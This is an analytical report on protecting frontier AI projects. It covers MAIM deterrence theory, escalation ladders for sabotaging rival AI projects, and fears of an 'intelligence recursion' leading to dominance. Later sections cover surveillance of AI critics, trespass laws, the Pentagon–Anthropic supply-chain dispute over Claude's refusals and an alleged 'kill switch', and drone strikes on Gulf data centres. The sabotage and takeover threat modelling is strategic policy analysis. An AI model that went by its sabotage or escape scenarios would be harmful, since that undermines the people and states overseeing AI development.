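The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons no rival could match, and perhaps a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the state lost control of it, everyone could be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear a project to build it whether or not the state kept control, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is finished.

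A leading state that expects its AI project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it. The theorists most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. They fear that it could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a worried state would escalate against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks. It would physically attack data centres only if these steps failed, and the final step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side chances to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this may be the default outcome, since states have often sabotaged rivals' military projects.

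Under MAIM, a rival acts against a dangerous AI project before it is complete, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat can deter even if nobody could trace the sabotage. They hope this deterrence would last for some years, until states can agree on a system they can verify.

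Threats alone could easily lead to hasty attacks, so the theorists also propose ways to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They would not fortify their projects, and they would build data centres in remote places so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps with help from AI, would let each side distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot.

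### What this means for protection

Hendrycks and colleagues still want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists and to guard against insiders. But they doubt that any company could keep out a superpower, and they think trying would raise the risk of escalation. Their advice amounts to roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, says that people who prefer MAIM should favour remote data centres and oppose SL5, while people who want the United States to win the race should favour hardened and dispersed data centres.

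The right level of security would be difficult to set, because many protections work against both criminals and states. An isolated network keeps out thieves, but it also hides the research from foreign intelligence agencies, and MAIM depends on those agencies being well informed. One defender of the theory even counts a rival state's theft of weights as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A developer that accepted this view would have to consider a break-in either disastrous or stabilising, depending on who was behind it.

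Protecting AI projects only partly is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

MAIM also conflicts with the purpose of critical infrastructure policy, which is to keep important facilities running. A government could try to harden the data centres that serve hospitals and banks and leave the ones that train models exposed, but companies can switch chips between the two jobs, so the distinction might not last. Designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure could also make the threat of sabotage less believable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, so a rival would have more reason to leave designated data centres alone.

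Delaney's list of ways to delay a project includes assassinating leading researchers, but MAIM does not require leaving them unprotected. Guarding them well might lead a rival to attack machines instead.

### A worked example

Suppose one state leads a rival in AI. The leader can race for superintelligence or hold back, and the rival can attack the leader's project or wait. The invented scores below show how much each side values each outcome.

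| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back, rival waits | 50 | 50 |
| Leader races, rival waits | 100 | 0 |
| Leader races, sabotage stops the project | 20 | 40 |
| Leader races, sabotage fails | 90 | −10 |
| Leader holds back, rival attacks by mistake | 20 | 20 |

Assume for now that the rival can see what the leader is doing, and let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project. Attacking a leader that races gives the rival 40q − 10(1 − q) on average, or 50q − 10, so attacking is better than waiting if q is above 20%. A leader that races and expects an attack gets 20q + 90(1 − q) on average, or 90 − 70q. Holding back gives it 50, which is better only if q is above 57%.

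- If q is above 57%, the leader holds back and no attack takes place. This is MAIM working as its supporters intend.
- If q is between 20% and 57%, the leader races anyway and the rival attacks.
- If q is below 20%, the rival does not attack and the leader wins the race.

Protection lowers q. Cutting it from 80% to 40% would turn a peaceful standoff into a conflict, while cutting it to 10% would prevent the attack but leave the rival dominated. The amount of damage sabotage does also matters. If a successful attack only delayed the leader, leaving it with a score of 45 instead of 20, the leader would hold back only if q were above 89%.

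Now suppose q is 80%, high enough to deter, but the rival cannot tell whether the leader is racing. If the leader is racing, attacking gives the rival 30 and waiting gives it 0. If the leader is not racing, attacking gives it 20 and waiting gives it 50. The rival therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to be racing. The rival may also fear a mistaken attack on its own project, which makes waiting less attractive. If that fear cuts the value of waiting beside a leader that is not racing from 50 to 25, the rival would attack at any chance above 14%.

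The leader's incentives change too. If it expects an attack whatever it does, it gets 34 on average by racing and only 20 by holding back, so it races. A threat of sabotage therefore deters racing only if the leader believes that holding back will prevent an attack.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. That objection is too sweeping, because in this example MAIM does settle into one when sabotage is reliable and both sides can see clearly. The objection is stronger when they can't see clearly.

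In reality both states may have projects, and one may be ahead of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and the gap between them is central to the model. A state that is ahead can risk pausing, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners on safety to catch up.

Nuclear deterrence makes waiting much safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where I is the investment, D is the damage if the strike fails, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 when π is 90%, but 9,100 when π is 10%. The model has no such deterrent in an AI race, because it assumes that the loser would be too weak to retaliate.

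### Criticisms and replies

#### Seeing a rival's progress in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misread each other's AI projects. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much and leave little trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model it had trained cheaply. The United States might also see a threat where there was none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

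In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it gets those inspections by threatening to attack when the rival crosses it. Abecassis also thought that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

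Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think deterrence can work with a vague threshold, since no country has tested exactly which cyberattack would bring American nuclear retaliation. Small early attacks could show where the threshold is. They say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

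This last reply is only partly convincing. Uncertainty is a problem for every approach, but under MAIM governments would use force based on uncertain evidence. The proposed line is also becoming harder to locate, because AI agents already do a growing share of the research at companies such as OpenAI, and there may be no clear moment when the work becomes fully automatic.

#### Whether sabotage would delay a project for long

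Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. If someone corrupts a model's training, developers can return to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the AI war games that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept going.

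Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that stopping an AI project to avoid sabotage leaves a state about as badly off as sabotage would, so the state may as well continue and hope to avoid it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it stops nobody. A state threatened with sabotage might avoid the riskiest methods, and it would have to spend money on defence that could have gone to research. If it kept fortifying its project despite repeated warnings, it would at least reveal its intentions.

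A delay matters more when the lead is small. In the earlier Anthropic example, the company would regain its previous computing power in a little over four months. That delay would matter little if the leader were years ahead, but it could erase most of a six-month lead. Sabotage is therefore most useful between close competitors. Unless a recursion is near, they also have the least reason to fear sudden domination.

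#### Whether the threats are believable

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might not dare to carry out its threat of sabotage. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They would also need to be very confident that AI was about to become decisive, when most people regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

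Hendrycks and Khoja think such norms will change as governments come to understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the lower steps of the ladder need no new doctrine.

The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling offered another way to make a frightening threat believable. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recounts Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but each can act in ways that raise the chance of a fire. MAIM's ladder could make threats believable in the same way, since a limited cyberattack might lead to a war that neither side chose, but that risk also makes the ladder dangerous.

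A rival will take these risks only if it expects superintelligence to leave it helpless, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks that fear is exaggerated. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. In another chapter, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could start a war as easily as a correct one.

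Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and 60% that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance for the whole chain of events. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a theory can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

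#### Whether dispersal defeats the threat

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a developer might train its models across many sites or underground. Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that the chip supply chain is fragile, and that protecting everything would slow a developer down. The evidence on concentration suggests that each side is partly right. Stopping all AI work in the United States would require hitting dozens of sites, but a rival could set one company back severely by disabling its largest campus. MAIM is therefore more plausible against a single project than against a country. It would become less plausible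 if developers learned to train their best models across distant sites, unless governments agreed to keep computing power concentrated.

### Alternatives to mutual vulnerability

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Governments could monitor these more easily than a research programme, but the earlier line would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

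Several RAND researchers instead want to make AI projects hard to knock out. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development while dispersing, hardening and duplicating their own facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making the American AI industry resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when secure nuclear forces gave each superpower less reason to strike first.

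In the worked example, these researchers want to push q below 20% on both sides. That would remove the temptation to attack, but it would not stop the leader from racing. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without one country suddenly dominating the other. If he is wrong, resilience could protect the project that a rival most fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, whether or not the data centres are protected.

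### Whether any government has adopted MAIM

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM as a doctrine. Its creators presented it partly as a prediction. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said they expected it to become the default as countries recognised the possibility.

American policy conflicts with the idea of leaving AI projects open to sabotage. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes President Trump saying in September that "Whoever wins AI wins". It also cites a 2025 executive order that compared the race for technological dominance to the Manhattan Project. The administration's security plans for government and private data centres would make American projects less vulnerable.

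China does not seem to have embraced the theory either. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which wide use matters as much as building the best model. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf were not an example of MAIM, since Iran's stated concern was that the centres supported enemy military operations. But public statements reveal little about the lower steps of the ladder, because a state quietly spying on or degrading a rival's project would have no reason to announce it.

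## The objection that special status threatens protest and gives governments control

A government that protects AI companies has to decide whom it is protecting them from and what it wants in return. Critics fear that officials and company security teams will treat lawful opponents of AI as potential terrorists, and that a government that calls a company strategic will try to control it.

### Lawful opposition as a security threat

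*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), in the progressive magazine the American Prospect, described critical infrastructure status as a way for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share more information about US citizens. Boguslaw's unnamed sources expected the status mainly to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. In another article, Boguslaw argued that companies would also gain influence over what federal agencies regard as a threat.

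Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* raises the related objection that officials make ordinary political disagreement look like a security problem when they group everyone who opposes AI projects under "anti-tech extremism". People oppose these projects for many reasons, including water use, electricity bills, job losses and corporate power.

That category could include a large part of the population. Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre near their homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Most opponents use ordinary political channels. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres in the November midterm elections, including at least 17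 complete bans.

#### The police and homeland security documents

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from DHS, the FBI and fusion centres (the roughly 80 offices through which federal, state and local agencies share intelligence). In one document, quoted in an excerpt on SoylentNews, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that disruption from AI over the next five years could lead to large protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism.

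WIRED connected the documents to NSPM-7, President Trump's memorandum on domestic terrorism. WIRED reported that the memorandum directs the Justice Department to target people with "anti-American", "anti-Christian" or "anti-capitalism" beliefs. Melinda Haas, in an article republished by Techdirt, called it the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. Critics therefore fear the new category could lead to criminal charges as well as surveillance.

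The Intercept obtained a bulletin that the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre housed in the Philadelphia Police Department, sent to police agencies across the country in December 2025 (Sledge and Biddle, 2026, *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*). The centre's analysts thought violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres, and they listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly.

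The evidence in the bulletin was thin. It included one anonymous internet user's wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to a revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. The analysts admitted they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area, but still told police that three planned sites could attract protests.

In these documents, the agencies argue that a few extremists might attack data centres and that police should be ready. That concern is reasonable, since someone has already firebombed an AI executive's home. But the Philadelphia analysts offered little that would help police tell an attacker from a protester. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that agencies have a long tradition of treating protest, or even strong opinions, as a precursor to violence.

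The duty to warn in NSM-22 is narrower, since it covers only specific and credible threats to infrastructure. The Philadelphia bulletin would probably not qualify, because its writers had no specific threat to report. A rule that limited all information sharing about AI's critics to such threats would answer much of the objection.

#### Private reports on data centre critics

Companies can also buy intelligence about their opponents. In March 2025 RANE Network, an intelligence firm, offered the federal energy regulator an assessment of growing hostility to the technology sector, according to documents Boguslaw obtained. The assessment would cover the causes of the hostility, the role of misinformation and the risks to supply chains. In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts discussed artists, environmentalists, labour unions and laid-off workers, and warned that some anti-tech and environmental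 groups had a history of violent extremism. RANE did not respond to Boguslaw's requests for comment.

Kroll, a large investigations firm, offers data centre operators intelligence on labour tensions and activism. Liferaft, an online surveillance company, analysed thousands of posts for a July 2026 report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives. Its analysts watched for a shift from personal frustration to "coordinated rhetoric", because that is how movements organise. But lawful movements organise the same way, so the shift is weak evidence that anyone plans violence.

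Boguslaw calls these products dossiers on critics. The ones the article describes deal mostly with trends, groups and online posts, so they are weaker evidence that firms keep files on named individuals. They do show that there is a market for reports that discuss protest and terrorism together.

#### Anthropic's monitoring of activism

Boguslaw found more direct evidence of monitoring by a developer in a 2026 Anthropic job advertisement. It was for an intelligence specialist, with a salary of $180,000 to $230,000, who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The threats listed included activism, alongside terrorism, crime and spying by foreign states.

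In a podcast recorded in 2025, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described the company using a risk detection service called Samdesk. An executive was visiting a large city when Samdesk warned, about an hour ahead, that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Anthropic's security team planned a different route and took the executive in through a hotel service entrance. This use of monitoring was mild because it kept the executive away from the protest without interfering with the protesters.

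Another Anthropic security manager said on the podcast that the goal was "predictive and preventative" threat management. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment, but it had told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it follows concerning behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", which it said helps it notice escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company later reported to police.

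A user told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. Police did not arrest the man, who later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Few people would want a company to ignore such a message, but without the text, police could not judge for themselves how serious the threat was.

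Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because a company that stays silent could face heavy liability if a crime follows. But he warned, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that as AI companies become more hated, they will be under more pressure to report people whom police should not be targeting.

#### What designation would add

All of this monitoring began without a designated AI sector, so supporters of designation can fairly say that designation did not cause it. Refusing to designate AI companies would not stop a fusion centre from collecting posts or a developer from hiring analysts.

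Designation could still make the problem worse. A lead agency would have to exchange threat information with AI companies, so a company's notes on a "person of interest" could end up in government files, where the person would find it much harder to correct a mistake. That would depend on the rules for sharing. Neither the American Security Project nor ARI makes limits on information about protesters a central part of its proposal.

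### Higher penalties for trespass

State criminal law poses a different danger, because many states punish trespass more severely at a pipeline, power plant or other facility they class as critical infrastructure. According to DeSmog's *ALEC, Corporate-Funded Bill Mill, Considers Model State Bill* (2017), the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which connects state legislators with corporations and drafts bills for them, based its first model law of this kind on two Oklahoma bills from 2017. Schneider, in *States challenge right to protest damage to water, land, environment*, counted 18 states with such laws.

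The laws usually raise the penalty for ordinary trespass based on where it happens. Some create a more serious crime for trespassers who interrupt operations or cause damage. The examples below come from the *US Protest Law Tracker*, a database run by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL).

| State and year | Entering without permission | Further provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2021 | Felony, up to 6 years in prison | Causing any amount of damage can bring 20 years |
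| Alabama, 2022 | Misdemeanour, up to 1 year | Interfering with operations while trespassing can bring 1 to 10 years |
| Florida, 2024 | Felony, up to 5 years, if the person had notice to keep out | Legislators removed a proposed felony for defacing or altering property |

Trespass on private land in Florida generally carries at most 60 days in jail, while the maximum for trespass on critical infrastructure is about 30 times as long. ICNL points out that in Arkansas, people who held a peaceful sit-in at a pipeline construction site and painted slogans on the materials could face long prison sentences.

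Some states also target organisers. Alabama's law defines "person" to include nonprofits, so a group that supports a protest could face charges if people trespass. The West Virginia Legislature's *HB 3504* (2025) makes it a crime to conspire to trespass at a critical infrastructure facility if the trespass takes place.

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026) goes further, adding unauthorised entry of critical infrastructure to the acts that can count as terrorism, with a sentence of 5 to 20 years at hard labour. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to intimidate or coerce the public, or to influence government policy by the same means. Most protesters want to influence policy, so whether a protester who trespassed was a terrorist would depend on what a jury considers coercion. The bill also treats flying a drone over a fenced facility without permission as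 unauthorised entry.

These laws have led to few arrests so far, according to Schneider. Their larger effect may be to discourage people from protesting, which is much harder to measure.

#### Whether the laws cover data centres

It is unclear whether any state has enacted a trespass law of this type that names data centres, though legislators have tried. Some years before the AI boom, AP's *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature* described a bill that listed data centres with pipelines and power plants and would have fined organisations up to $100,000 for sponsoring an action. The bill went to Matt Mead, then the governor, for a decision. Louisiana's 2026 bill covers oil fields and water systems but does not mention data centres.

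Other laws might apply to them indirectly. A Virginia law from April 2026 punishes intentional damage to information technology systems used for public services or critical infrastructure, according to LegiList's *SB 743* (2026). Florida's law covers telecommunications facilities, which could include some buildings that also house servers.

A newer ALEC draft, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, lists data centres by name, along with cable landing stations and internet exchange points. In any state that adopted it, data centres would count as critical infrastructure. A legislator submitted the draft, and it becomes official ALEC policy only if a task force and ALEC's board approve it.

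Federal designation would not automatically bring data centres under these laws, because each state writes its own definition. But the ALEC draft also covers any facility "so vital" that its loss would be debilitating, which is close to the federal wording. In a state with a definition like that, a prosecutor could cite federal designation as evidence that a data centre qualifies.

#### Drafting that separates violence from protest

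Supporters of these laws reply that the laws punish conduct, not opinions, and that careful drafting can protect peaceful protest. The ALEC draft, for example, says that protest and civil disobedience do not by themselves establish terrorist intent, which prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

That clause protects against a terrorism charge but not against the draft's other crimes. A person who sat peacefully in a restricted area would still commit a misdemeanour, and a second conviction would be a felony. The draft also makes "defacing" infrastructure a felony, with no minimum amount of damage, so a protester who painted a slogan on a wall could face the same charge as someone who smashed a transformer.

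An Alabama bill took another common approach, stating that nothing in it prevents lawful assembly, peaceful petition or labour disputes (Alabama Legislature, 2025). Kansas legislators added similar language in 2021 after complaints about free speech, according to Sunflower State Journal's *Legislature passes infrastructure protest bill*. These clauses may reassure people, but they mostly restate rights the Constitution already protects, and they do not help a protester who crosses a property line.

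The Illinois bill *SB3093* offers a better model because it would require prosecutors to prove that a trespasser intended to damage, destroy or tamper with the facility. Someone who blocked a gate could still face an ordinary trespass charge, while someone who cut a cable would face the higher penalty. A state that wanted to protect data centres without punishing protest more harshly could copy this rule and add a minimum amount of damage for a felony.

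### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The second objection is about companies' freedom to refuse government requests. A government may object when a company it considers vital to national security refuses one. The most important recent example involves Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on February 27, 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

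Hegseth issued the formal decision on March 3, calling Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in defence work. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

#### The two court rulings

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one of the two decisions. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could sabotage its own model, for example with a hidden "kill switch", according to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Lin called the government's conduct "Orwellian". The Pentagon conceded that it had not told Congress, as the law required, which milder measures it had considered.

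Lin ruled for Anthropic again on August 27. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin found that it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. It concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), under which a risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent. The judges said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon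 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority of the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They did not require proof that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in government hands, and the government had dropped that claim about its special version of Claude, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Almost any AI supplier could fail the majority's test, since all of them train their models and most update them.

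Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

#### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed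 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic has so far won under one law and lost under the other, so its exclusion from Defense Department work remains in force. The exclusion does not apply to the rest of the federal government.

#### The arguments on each side

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the label in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prevented customers from using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, and that many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons. A contractor that depended on Claude might then be unable to do its job. This is a reasonable concern about reliability, although the restrictions Michael described are broader than the two that started the dispute.

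Critics reply that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the court that the ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth announced the decision four days before issuing the formal findings. They also warned that developers might stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could be grounds for exclusion.

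EFF, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic for a different reason. It argued that designing a language model involves expressive choices, so forcing a company to remove its safeguards amounts to compelled speech.

The Pentagon's later conduct makes its position harder to assess. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact terms may differ, but the Pentagon seems willing to accept some limits of this kind.

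### How much control designation would add

The supply chain label and critical infrastructure designation are nearly opposites. An agency uses the label to protect itself from a company's products, while designation commits the government to helping protect the company. The Defense Production Act differs from both because it lets the government place demands on a company whose products it needs.

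| Measure | Why the government uses it | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure designation | Losing the company's services would harm the country | Priority for federal help, and no binding rules by itself |
| Supply chain risk label | The company's products might endanger government systems | Loss of contracts, and contractors may have to stop using its products |
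| Defense Production Act | The country needs the company's products for national defence | It may have to fill government orders first |

The Pentagon was able to label Anthropic even though there was no critical infrastructure sector for AI, so the dispute is not evidence that creating one would give the government control. It does show how broadly officials may interpret their existing powers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could let agencies use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with government needs.

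Designation could still increase pressure on companies in less formal ways. A developer that relied on the government for threat intelligence, staff vetting and a secure site on federal land would have more to lose in an argument with the Pentagon. Governments could reduce this risk by tying the help to published criteria, so that officials could not withdraw it over a dispute about contract terms.

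#### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of their other business. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys can face criminal penalties. The act also provides loans and purchase commitments to expand production, lets officials demand information from industry, and gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under approved agreements. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

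The government has already applied the act to AI. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering power to require developers to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Designation is directly relevant to the act, which defines national defence to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. A president could therefore use the act to get transformers or chips to a damaged data centre before other customers, or to make a developer give priority to a utility that needed the developer's model to recover from a cyberattack. Designation would make such orders easier to justify, though the president can already give priority to military contracts without it.

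It is much less clear that the act could force a developer to drop its limits on how customers use a model. Priority orders are meant to put the government first in line for something the company already sells. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product, or that the limits are part of its regular terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract.

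### Electricity and the advantage of large firms

Special status might also help AI companies while harming other people. A regulator that treated data centres as critical might keep them running during a power shortage while homes and small businesses lost electricity. Designation does not require this, and some states have done the opposite. A 2025 Texas law lets utilities respond to grid stress by disconnecting customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *State Regulation of Data Centers in 2026*. WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* reports that a Delaware law signed in August 2026 requires very large data centres to cut their power use at times of peak demand.

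The risk would grow if designated sites won exemptions from such rules. Some data centres run services that hospitals and emergency workers depend on. A regulator could protect those services and still require the owner to pause model training, which can usually wait a few hours.

Special status could also put smaller developers at a disadvantage, because complying with security rules often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A programme that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion but 10% at one earning $500 million. Large firms can also afford staff to attend government councils and comment on draft standards, so they may shape the rules their competitors have to follow.

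Policymakers could reduce the burden by applying strict rules only to the largest sites and most capable models. The American Security Project's narrow definition of the sector would partly do this. But the largest companies would then also receive most of the help, and free warnings and government-backed security might persuade a cautious bank or hospital to choose them over a smaller rival. Giving smaller developers the same threat warnings would remove some of that advantage and take little extra work, since a warning written for one company can often help others.

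## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres showed

Much of the debate about protecting AI companies depends on whether a state would attack data centres in a war and what it would gain. The best evidence comes from the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases, and some of its drones hit Amazon cloud facilities. These were general cloud sites, and there is no public sign that a frontier developer trained models there. The strikes are therefore better evidence about data centres as wartime targets than about the effects of attacking AI research.

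### The strikes of March 1

Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon at first mentioned only "objects" striking one site, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). Late on March 2 the company confirmed that drones had directly struck both sites and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Iran may have been aiming at something near the Bahrain site, so it is not certain that it targeted three data centres on March 1.

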